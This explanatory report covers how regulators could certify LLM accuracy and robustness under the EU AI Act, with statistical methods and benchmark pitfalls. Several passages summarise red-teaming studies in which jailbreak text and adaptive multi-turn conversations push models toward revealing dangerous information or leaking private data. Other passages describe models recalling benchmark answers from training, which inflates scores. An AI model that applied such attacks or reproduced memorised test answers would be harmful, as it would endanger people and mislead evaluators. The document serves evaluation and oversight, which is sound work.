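# Certifying the accuracy and robustness of large language models for regulators

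## What the law asks for and what a certificate would have to show

Certification means showing, with evidence that an outside party can check, that a product has the properties its maker claims. Inspectors have long certified lifts, boilers and aircraft engines. Certifying large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is much newer. Regulators are starting to receive accuracy scores, robustness test results and descriptions of training data for these models. Accuracy is the share of inputs, from a stated source, for which the output is correct. Robustness is how far a model's behaviour stays acceptable when somebody changes the inputs in stated ways, for instance by adding typing errors.

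A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. Developers set the weights by training the network on a very large amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. The software usually picks each fragment partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

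A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a rule for marking the answers. A metric is a quantity calculated from the marked answers, such as the share that are right, or the share that change when a typing error is added to the question. One model can score very differently on two benchmarks that both report "accuracy", so an accuracy score means little without knowing the questions and the marking rule.

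In a hypothetical case, a software firm builds a chatbot on a language model licensed from a large developer, and a public agency gives it to the case handlers who decide on sickness benefit. A case handler types in the facts of an application and asks whether the rules on self-employment exclude the claimant. The firm advertises 92% accuracy in its brochure. An official assessing that figure would want to know at least which questions the firm used, who marked the answers, and whether the tested chatbot is the same one the agency uses. Whether anyone has to supply those facts depends on which part of the law applies.

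### What Annex XI contains

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for models and for finished systems. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, counts large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as general-purpose models. A high-risk AI system is one for use in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, credit or public benefits, or one that forms part of certain regulated products.

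The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the contents of a technical file. It includes no accuracy or robustness metrics and sets no thresholds. People often mistakenly cite it as the place where the Act names accuracy, robustness and dataset quality as metrics for language models.

Section 1 of the annex applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. They must also describe the training process, the main design choices, the computing power used and the energy consumed. For data, they must report the type and provenance, the number of data points and their main characteristics. They must also explain how they obtained, selected and curated the data, including methods such as cleaning and filtering, and describe any measures to detect unsuitable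 sources or identifiable biases. These requirements apply only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A provider could fully meet the data requirement by truthfully describing a poor data set.

Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning risk specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of these models must add a detailed description of their evaluation strategies, with results, criteria, metrics and a method for identifying limitations. The word "metrics" appears nowhere else in Annex XI, and the provider chooses which metrics to use. The evaluation may be based on public protocols and tools or on other methods. Where applicable, providers must also describe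 adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. In the voluntary Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), the transparency chapter covers Section 1 for every provider, and a measure in the safety and security chapter covers Section 2.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires every provider's technical file to include "the results of its evaluation", with Annex XI as the minimum content. So a provider of a smaller model must also include some evaluation results, although Section 1 of the annex does not specify which results, on what questions, or in how much detail. The provider must give the file to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement arm for AI) or a national authority on request, but the public does not see it. Providers of models with public weights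 and a free and open-source licence need not keep the file unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 53 also empowers the Commission to set measurement methods that would make the documentation "comparable and verifiable", in particular for training compute and energy consumption. The checkable numbers legislators had in mind for language models were therefore mainly about resources. Annex XI currently has no accuracy or robustness metric, but the Commission could add one through a delegated act, without a new law.

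### Where accuracy, robustness and data quality do appear

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the main provision on accuracy and robustness, and it applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article specifies neither a numerical level nor a method of measurement, but it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

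The remaining paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 15* page are more concrete about accuracy than about robustness. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. For robustness, the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, in particular those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Permitted means include backup and fail-safe plans. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system, but like Article 15, it prescribes no unit for that level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate and adversarially test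 them.

The cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 covers inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, though machine-learning researchers usually treat these as a robustness problem. This matters because a provider can now meet the article's cybersecurity requirements through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but has no such alternative for the accuracy and robustness requirements.

*Article 10* of the EU AI Act, which again applies to high-risk systems, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Unlike the descriptive items of Annex XI, these are quality criteria. They are hard to apply to a chatbot built on a licensed model. The firm can examine the few thousand benefit questions that it used for adjustment and testing, but probably not the developer's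 training corpus, and the article does not distinguish between the two.

Annex IV, the counterpart of Annex XI for high-risk systems, comes closest to what people attribute to Annex XI. The provider's file must state the metrics used to measure accuracy and robustness, and include test logs and test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed. It must also give the expected overall accuracy for the intended purpose, and the accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The provider must explain why the chosen metrics suit the system. The benefits chatbot's provider, for example, would have to explain how the "92%" figure measures something that matters to claimants.

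The phrase "quality or size of the data set" comes from Annex XIII, which lists the criteria by which the Commission may designate a model as one with systemic risk. The other criteria include the number of parameters, the training compute, the number of users and the model's benchmark results. The annex gives the number of tokens (text fragments) as an example of how to measure the data set, but this indicates little about quality. A high benchmark score under Annex XIII is a reason to place more duties on the provider, not evidence that the provider has met them. The common misreading of Annex XI probably comes from combining its text with Annex XIII's.

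The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, leaves Article 15 and Annexes IV, XI and XIII unchanged. It moves the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and adjusts the cross-references. It also lets smaller companies supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. Its larger changes concern suppliers and dates.

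### When a language model becomes part of a high-risk system

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives an example similar to the sickness-benefit chatbot. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision, even though the case handler remains responsible for it. A chatbot that only looks up facts for the case handler, such as the applicant's age, falls in the same category, but an exception for narrow procedural tasks means it is not high-risk as long as the case handler must review what it supplies. The sickness-benefit chatbot interprets rules for individual cases, so it is high-risk. A chatbot on the agency's website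 that explains benefits in general terms does not evaluate anyone's eligibility and would probably fall outside the category.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the same examples and explain the concern behind the rule, which is that a faulty system could wrongly judge someone ineligible or single them out for further inspection. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

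The software firm is the chatbot's provider, so it must meet the Article 15 duties for the whole system. The system consists of the language model, the standing instructions the firm places before each question, any store of legal texts the software searches, and any filters on the output. A score the developer published for the model alone does not measure the whole system. The firm did not train the model and may never see its weights.

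Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists what the developer of a model must give to firms that build on it: the model's intended tasks, use policy, architecture and formats, and the type, provenance and curation of the data. The list does not include evaluation results or metrics. Article 53 adds a general duty to give these firms a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", and developers will no doubt differ on whether that requires test results.

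The Omnibus somewhat strengthens the builder's position. Under the new wording of Article 25, which now expressly mentions AI models, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of this duty finable. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. The article sets the purpose of the agreement but leaves its contents to the parties, so how much access the provider gets will still depend on how well it negotiates.

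A different rule applies if there is no software firm and the agency itself uses a general office assistant for questions of eligibility. The agency then becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and grant "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the agency would then have to meet its duties as provider without the original provider's help.

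### When each duty applies

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the start date for general-purpose models. The table gives the dates for the provisions above.

| Provision | Whom it concerns | Relevant content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI, Section 1 | All providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones | Description of data, provenance and curation | 2 August 2025 |
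| Annex XI, Section 2 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluation strategies and results, with metrics of the provider's choice | 2 August 2025 |
| Annex XIII | The Commission, when it designates models with systemic risk | Quality or size of the data set, benchmark results | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Quality criteria for data | 2 December 2027 for Annex III areas such as benefits; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
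| Article 15 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, declared accuracy metrics, signed test reports | The same two dates |
| Article 25 | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Information and technical access | The same two dates |

Enforcement of the general-purpose rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the official transitional rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. As of December 2026, an authority can therefore demand an Annex XI file for a model released on or after 2 August 2025. Providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to declare an accuracy level under Article 15.

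The wait may be even longer for the benefits chatbot. High-risk systems already in use on the starting date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. An agency that installs the chatbot in early 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design would have until that deadline. If the firm replaces the underlying language model in 2028, the rules would apply sooner if the replacement counts as a "significant" design change. The Omnibus contains no test for deciding this, although a new model could alter every answer the chatbot gives.

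### The four parts of a certificate

Suppose the agency does not want to wait, and asks the firm for a certificate of accuracy now. A certificate, in the sense that matters here, is a stated claim about a model or system, with evidence that a second party can check and that could show the claim to be false. (The Act also uses the word for the documents that outside assessment bodies issue, which may or may not meet this definition.)

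It helps to write the claim out. Let M be the chatbot as the agency runs it. Let D be the operating distribution, the mix of questions that case handlers actually put to it. Let O be the oracle, a fixed rule or program that returns 1 if an answer is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The accuracy of M on D is then

acc(M, D) = Pr[ O(x, M(x)) = 1 ], where x is a question drawn at random from D.

The probability also covers the randomness in the model's own answers. A certificate of accuracy would assert something like acc(M, D) ≥ 0.95. A robustness claim has a similar form, except that the answers must stay acceptable across a specified set of changes to each question. However, a test measures acc(M′, D′), where M′ is the system tested in the laboratory and D′ is the source of the test questions. That measurement supports the claim only if four conditions hold, and any one of them can fail even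 when the other three hold.

The specification defines which inputs the claim covers, which outputs count as right (O), and what failure rate is tolerable. It fails if O is vague. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells the claimant that they qualify, but omits that the application must arrive within three weeks. One marker accepts the answer and another rejects it. With enough such cases, the same set of answers could be scored as either 92% or 80% correct. Further testing would not resolve this, because the markers disagree about what counts as a right answer.

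A certificate also needs evidence that would convince someone who does not trust the firm that acc(M′, D′) ≥ 0.95. A perfect score on forty questions is not enough. Even a thousand questions are of little use if the firm ran ten versions of the test and reported the best, or if the model's training data already contained the answers. The evidence can also be a mathematical proof about the network.

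The link shows that M′ is M. The firm may have tested honestly in March, but the developer may have replaced the model in June and kept the same product name. Someone may have rewritten the standing instructions, or switched to a compressed copy of the weights to save on computing costs. In each case the test report is still accurate, but it describes a system the agency does not run.

Validity in use concerns the step from D′ to D. Test questions the firm took from a training manual are complete, correctly spelled and about one rule at a time, whereas case handlers paste in half a letter from a claimant and ask what to do. Validity can also lapse over time. If parliament changes the sickness-benefit rules in January, the right answers change and an unchanged chatbot becomes less accurate. A certificate therefore needs either an expiry date or a stated condition under which it stops being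 valid.

These distinctions separate three activities that a compliance file can easily blur: documenting, testing and certifying. Documenting a score means writing it down. The checklist in *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether robustness test reports exist. An auditor can tick both for a chatbot that is wrong half the time, provided the file records that error rate. Testing means running the system on questions and marking the answers, which establishes a fact about one system, one set of questions and one day. Certifying means connecting such facts to a claim about the system in use, in a form that an outsider could refute. Annex XI calls for documentation, while Annex IV calls for signed documentation of tests, which at least identifies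 someone to hold responsible if the reports are false. Neither annex obliges the provider to supply all four parts.

How much of a certificate an outsider can check depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the authority can only send questions and read the replies. This is enough to estimate accuracy on a fresh sample of questions without relying on the firm's figures, but the authority has to trust that the case handlers' system uses the same weights as the one it tested. With white-box access, the authority can also read the weights and the values the network computes internally. It can then compare the tested weights with those in use, and try to prove properties of the network that no number of questions could establish.

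An Annex XI file gives neither kind of access, since it consists of descriptions. Providers of open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold may not have to produce this file, but anyone can download and examine the weights. If the benefits chatbot runs on such a model, the authority may have less documentation but be able to verify more for itself. It would still need the firm's instructions, legal texts and filters to rebuild the system that the case handlers use.

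## What a sample of test questions can certify about accuracy

An authority with black-box access to the benefits chatbot can ask it a fresh sample of questions, but not every possible question. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose a test of whether a person or a machine understands a subject. They point out that certainty would require asking every question within the subject's scope, which is impossible for any scope of interest. If the authority samples questions at random instead, it accepts a known chance of error that depends mainly on how many questions it asks.

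### From a score to an interval

The authority first fixes D, the source of questions, for example a pool of 20,000 queries that case handlers typed last year. It draws n of them at random, puts each to the chatbot in a new session, and applies the oracle to each answer. Let k be the number of correct answers. If the draws are independent and each has the same probability p = acc(M, D) of a correct answer, then k follows the binomial distribution:

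Pr(exactly k correct) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

The authority knows k and wants to estimate p. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, gives a confidence interval for p by ruling out values that would make the observed k surprising. For 95% confidence, the lower limit is the value of p at which k or more correct answers would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The method is slightly conservative, so its intervals contain the true value of p in at least 95% of samples.

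Suppose the chatbot answers 285 of 300 questions correctly. Its score is 95%, and the interval runs from 91.9% to 97.2%. This result does not support a certificate that acc(M, D) ≥ 0.95, since a chatbot with 94% accuracy would score at least this well about one time in four. With 300 questions, the whole interval lies above 95% only if at least 293 answers are correct. Asking ten times as many questions makes the interval only a bit more than three times narrower. With 2,850 correct answers out of 3,000, it runs from 94.2% to 95.8%.

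The 95% describes the method. In the long run, an authority that issues many certificates this way will be wrong about at most 5% of the intervals, but it will not know which ones.

A single accuracy figure also gives every error the same weight. To pass Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test, a system must earn a passing grade overall, which leaves room for some wrong answers and some "I don't know", and it must also avoid "ridiculous answers". An authority could set similar requirements for the chatbot. It might accept that 5% of answers omit a minor condition, but set a far stricter limit on answers that would deny benefits to somebody who plainly qualifies.

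### The cost of certifying rare failures

Suppose the stricter limit is one such answer in a thousand, and the authority runs n tests without seeing any. If the true failure rate were p, a clean run would have probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p or more with confidence 1 − α, the authority needs that probability to be at most α:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α, so n must be at least ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p), or roughly ln(1/α)/p when p is small.

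For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6. Certifying a limit of one failure in a thousand therefore takes 4,603 tests without a failure. Allowing for one failure raises the number to about 6,600. A lawyer who marks one answer a minute would need about two working weeks to mark 4,603 answers. For a limit of one in a billion, marking at the same rate would take about 8,800 years without a break.

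| Failure rate to rule out (99% confidence) | Tests needed, exact binomial method | Tests needed, Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,026 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10^18 |

The last column comes from Hoeffding's inequality (1963), a more general tool that applies to the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1. The probability that the true average exceeds the sample average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). With no failures in the sample, t has to be as small as p, which gives n ≥ ln(1/α)/(2p²). Because p is squared, the required n grows quickly as p shrinks. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest spread that values between 0 and 1 can have, which occurs when half the tests fail, even though the real spread is tiny when failures are very rare.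 Even for 285 correct answers out of 300, it gives an interval from 87.2% to 100%, much wider than the Clopper–Pearson interval.

This matters for proposals that borrow their target from aviation. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) suggest that an authority set a permitted failure probability and a range of inputs, and that the developer then use a robustness tool called RoMA to compute an upper bound on the failure rate by sampling. Their example is the aviation limit for safety-critical functions, 10^-9 failures per hour. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99% confidence, but they do not calculate it. It is about 2.3 × 10^18 samples, which would take 73,000 years at a million tests a second.

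Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is very conservative, and that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough. At a target of 10^-9, no model could pass, however good it was. Their case study of an automatic emergency brake describes the procedure but reports no measurements. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if one misread image counts as a failure, an hourly target of 10^-9 means a limit of about 10^-14 per image.

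The exact method would reduce the number of tests needed to certify a failure rate of one in a billion to 4.6 billion. That may be feasible for a small image classifier with automatic marking, but not for a chatbot whose answers a lawyer has to read. Aviation does not rely on this kind of sampling for its software. Levy and Perl explain that certifiers of traditional software review the source code, analyse its control flow and prove properties of it, but a neural network has no such source code to review. For legal advice marked by people, the strictest failure rate an authority could realistically certify by testing is probably around one in a few thousand answers.

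### Writing the distribution as a program

The agency's saved queries may be confidential or too few. A program can instead generate questions at random. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such programs.

A Lumos program starts from a graph, a set of items with labelled links between them. In one medical example, the items are drugs and diseases, and a link records that a drug treats a disease or is dangerous for people who have it. The program picks a drug at random, then a disease it treats and a disease that makes it dangerous. It inserts the two diseases into a template that asks which drug treats the first but is dangerous for people with the second. Because the graph contains the right answer, a simple text comparison can mark the response. Another command runs the program n times and passes the number of correct answers to the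 Clopper–Pearson calculation.

The medical graph has more than 100,000 items and about four million links, so a page of code defines far more questions than any benchmark contains. For a certificate, the main advantage is that the distribution is written down, so an outsider can read the program, object to a particular line, and rerun it with new random draws. The result still holds only for questions the program can generate.

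Chaudhary and colleagues designed Lumos to express several earlier certifiers, each of which had its own code. The medical example comes from one of these, a reading-comprehension certifier that places the relevant facts in a long passage and offers several possible answers.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) certifies how often a model answers without social bias. Each sample is a set of prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, all preceded by the same randomly generated text. A sample counts as a success if an automatic detector finds no bias between the answers, and refusals count as unbiased. Each certificate gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate, based on 50 samples. On prompts about professions with no added text, GPT-4's answers were unbiased 99.8% of the time. When the added text combined instructions from known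 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), GPT-4's average interval was 80–96%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was unbiased 100% of the time without added text, but its interval with the jailbreak text was 22–42%.

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025) presents the certifier for conversations. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues took dangerous requests from a public collection, such as how to make a toxin, and generated 100 less harmful questions on the same subject for each. They linked questions of similar meaning. A random walk along the links produces a conversation, which fails if any reply reveals the dangerous information. In one version the walk adapts, moving closer to the dangerous request after an answer and further away after a refusal.

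Wang and colleagues used 50 conversations per certificate, which was enough to show that some models were bad but hardly enough to show that any were good. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with jailbreak text added to some questions, the typical interval for the failure rate was 72–94%. For Amazon's Nova Premier, among the safest models they tested, it was 0–7%. Fifty conversations can't give a lower upper limit, because even with no failures the interval extends to 7.1%. Developers have since replaced most of these models, but the same limit would apply to their successors if tested with 50 conversations.

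Treating a whole conversation as one sample avoids combining per-turn guarantees, which gives a weaker guarantee for longer conversations. If each reply is safe with probability at least 0.99 whatever came before, the guarantee is 0.99^20, or about 82%, for a conversation of 20 turns and about 61% for 50 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains tighter bounds by grouping the states of a conversation into a few types and tracking how the safety margin changes between turns. In its experiments on six models, observed safety was higher than the certified bounds.

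The new applications of Lumos show how much the oracle and the settings matter, even when the statistics are sound. In one, Chaudhary and colleagues showed pictures from a driving simulator to Qwen2-VL, an Alibaba model that can read images, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. With 200 samples, the interval for correct answers was 78–88% in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. They conclude that the model gives incorrect and unsafe responses in rain at least 90% of the time. The interval supports "incorrect", but "unsafe" is more doubtful. In the failure they print, the model advises against the turn because visibility is poor, which is overcautious rather than dangerous. When asked whether the vehicle needed to stop, the same model did better in rain (79–90%) than in clear weather (49–61%).

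The other application concerns leaks of private email addresses. Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with Beaver, a program that computes sound bounds on the probability that a model does not reveal private data in response to a given prompt. Beaver considers all the answers the model could generate, so it needs more than black-box access. They ran Beaver on 50 random prompts in each of ten cases, with jailbreak text before each prompt. They combined the results with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but accounts for the spread observed in the sample.

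For Qwen-3 4B, a small text model, the average interval for keeping the address private was 52–76%, which implies at least a 24% chance of a leak. When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one ordinary answer per prompt, the interval was 94–99%. They attribute the gap to the default settings for picking each fragment of text, which affected the sampled answers but not Beaver's bounds. The two figures describe the same weights under different settings, so a certificate has to state which settings it covers. The 95% confidence applies to each of the ten intervals separately, so confidence in their average may be lower.

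### When another model marks the answers

A text comparison cannot grade most of the benefits chatbot's answers, and lawyers are expensive, so developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. The Clopper–Pearson interval then covers the rate at which the judge marks answers as correct, which may be quite different from the rate at which they are correct. GPT-4o graded the conversations in Wang and colleagues' study. The detector in Chaudhary and colleagues' bias study agreed with human raters in only 76% of cases.

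Let R be the chatbot's true failure rate, t the share of wrong answers that the judge flags as wrong (the true positive rate), and f the share of right answers that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate). On average, the judge flags a share f + (t − f)R of all answers. A lenient judge might have t = 60% and f = 1%. A chatbot that fails on 6.7% of questions would appear to fail on slightly less than 5% and pass a 5% limit.

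*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the system's failure rate R is at least the permitted rate r, and certifies the system only if the data make that assumption implausible. A type I error is certifying a system that is not good enough, and the person running the test chooses the tolerated probability of this, usually 5%. A type II error is failing to certify a system that is good enough.

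The procedure needs a small calibration set of answers that people have marked, and a much larger set that only the judge has marked. The evaluator runs the judge on the calibration set too, and estimates t and f by comparing its marks with the human ones. The permitted rate r then translates into a permitted share of flagged answers, r′ = f + (t − f)r. Because t and f are only estimates, the test subtracts a safety margin and certifies the system if the judge flags a smaller share of the large set than

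c = r′ − 1.645 × √[ r′(1 − r′)/N + r²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − r)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ].

Here N is the size of the large set, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a type I error. The first term under the root shrinks as the judge marks more answers, but the other two shrink only if people mark more answers.

Suppose the agency allows a 5% failure rate. Lawyers mark 400 of the chatbot's answers and find 10 wrong. The judge flags 9 of those 10, and also 39 of the 390 right ones, so t is 90% and f is 10%. The judge then marks another 10,000 answers. The formula gives r′ = 14% and c = 11.4%. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 2.5%, as the lawyers' marks suggest, the judge will flag about 12% of the large set, and the chatbot will probably fail the test. The lawyers' 400 marks alone would have been enough for it to pass, because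 10 wrong answers out of 400 rule out a failure rate above 4.2% with 95% confidence. Adding the 10,000 answers makes the test less able to show this, because the judge's false alarms far outnumber the real failures it catches.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge helps. With large samples, their test has fewer type II errors than human marks alone if and only if

(t − f)² > [ r²t(1 − t)/R + (1 − r)²f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ].

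For a 5% limit, a true failure rate of 2% and a judge that catches 90% of errors, f must be below about 0.5% to meet the condition. If the judge had wrongly flagged only one of the 390 right answers in the example above, the corrected limit would have corresponded to a true failure rate of about 3.9%. With the human marks alone, at most 12 of 400 answers can be wrong, or 3%. A good judge is therefore worth having, but the standard it must meet is very demanding when failures are rare.

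The guarantee is also looser than the paper's summary suggests. Feng and colleagues say they control type I errors in finite samples, but their theorem bounds the error rate by the chosen 5% plus a remainder. The remainder shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of wrong answers in the calibration set, so with 10 wrong answers it may not be negligible. They acknowledge that their normal approximation can be less precise when the calibration set is very small or failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

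Their experiments mostly use easier conditions. In simulations with a permitted failure rate of 25%, 100 human marks and 10,000 judge marks, the corrected test kept type I errors under control, but it outperformed human marks alone only when the judge was good enough. They found the same pattern with real data. Small Qwen and Llama models classified online comments from two datasets, Jigsaw and Hate Speech, as toxic or not, with a larger Llama model as the judge. In SafeRLHF, a dataset for testing the safety of generated answers, two Llama models judged the output of Alpaca-7B.

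In every setting, a hypothetical test given the exact values of t and f did better than any practical method. Feng and colleagues call the difference the "oracle gap", and it measures how much performance is lost to uncertainty about the judge. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, also often outperformed theirs. It takes the average of the judge's marks and corrects it by the judge's average error on the human-marked answers. Feng and colleagues argue that their method is more informative because its separate estimates of t and f help an evaluator choose a judge. For a regulator who only needs a pass or a fail, prediction-powered inference may well be the better choice.

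None of this helps if the human marks are unreliable. If two lawyers disagree about whether an answer is acceptable, t and f have no settled values, and any bias the human markers have will also bias the test.

### How the guarantee can fail

All of these calculations assume that the questions are drawn independently. Suppose the authority takes its 300 questions from 30 claimants' letters, ten from each. If the chatbot misreads a letter, it will probably get several of the ten wrong. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per letter and ρ is the correlation between results from the same letter. With ρ = 0.3, the 300 questions give about as much information as 81 independent ones, and a 95% score gives an interval of roughly 88–99% instead of 92–97%.

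Lumos prevents some forms of dependence by starting every run from the same state, but the tools it calls must do the same. Chaudhary and colleagues require that a judge model start a fresh session each time, and that no tool store earlier responses or change during the test. Similarly, a tested system such as a chatbot must not remember previous conversations, and its developer must not update the model during the test.

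Repeated testing is harder to detect. A chatbot whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing one test at 95% confidence. If the firm can run ten independent tests and submit the best, the chance rises to as much as 40%. Adding questions until the confidence interval clears the limit has a similar effect. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of attempts. To keep 99% confidence over ten attempts at certifying a failure rate below one in a thousand, each attempt needs about 6,900 questions answered without a failure, instead of 4,603. The correction works only if the authority knows the number of attempts. A firm can hide failed attempts, so the authority has good reason to draw the questions itself. The same problem arises when an evaluator tries several judges on the calibration set and keeps the most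 favourable one. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on separate data.

The provider has the most freedom in choosing D. Suppose the chatbot is right on 98% of simple questions about deadlines and 70% of questions about self-employment. A test with nine simple questions for every hard one would give an accuracy of about 95%, and an even mix would give 84%. Both figures can have valid confidence intervals, but those intervals don't show whether either mix resembles what people actually ask. Published results show differences at least as large. For DeepSeek-R1 on chemical and biological weapons, Wang and colleagues' typical interval for the failure rate was 22–50% when each question followed naturally from the last, and 55–82% when the questions came in random order with some jailbreak text.

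An average can also hide poor accuracy for one group, and the group figures that Annex IV requires need many more questions. If the 300 questions cover ten groups equally, each group gets 30, and even a perfect score gives a lower limit of only 88.4%. To show 95% accuracy for every group by the same method, the authority would need at least 72 questions per group, with every answer correct.

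## Why benchmark scores do not carry over to deployed behaviour

Suppose the benefits chatbot scores 95% on a published set of legal questions, and the firm concludes that it will be 95% accurate at the agency. The score is the share of benchmark questions on which the tested model M′ gave the answer in the key. The agency needs acc(M, D), the installed chatbot's accuracy on case handlers' questions. The difference has four parts:

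score − acc(M, D) = sampling error + marking error + question gap + product gap.

Marking error arises when the answer key or the judge differs from the correct oracle. The question gap, acc(M′, D′) − acc(M′, D), is the effect of asking the benchmark's questions instead of the case handlers'. The product gap, acc(M′, D) − acc(M, D), is the effect of testing something other than the installed system. A confidence interval covers only the sampling error, while the other parts can be positive or negative and do not shrink with a larger test.

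### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that a programmer has since resolved. The model gets the report or request and the old code, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the problems for faults, and developers widely quoted its scores. OpenAI stopped reporting those scores in February 2026.

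OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems, or about 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

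Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved everything else would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. A model could score above about 84% only by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the answers.

There was evidence that models had seen the benchmark's problems during training. The problems come from public software projects, and many model developers train on those projects' code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model needed only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written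 reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's history.

Leaked answers raise a score and over-strict tests lower it, and a regulator cannot tell from the score alone how large either effect is. The audit also looked only at problems that a model often failed. Such an audit is good at finding answer keys that reject right answers, but it will miss most keys that accept wrong ones. An authority that wants to check a benchmark should review a random sample of its questions, including those the model passed.

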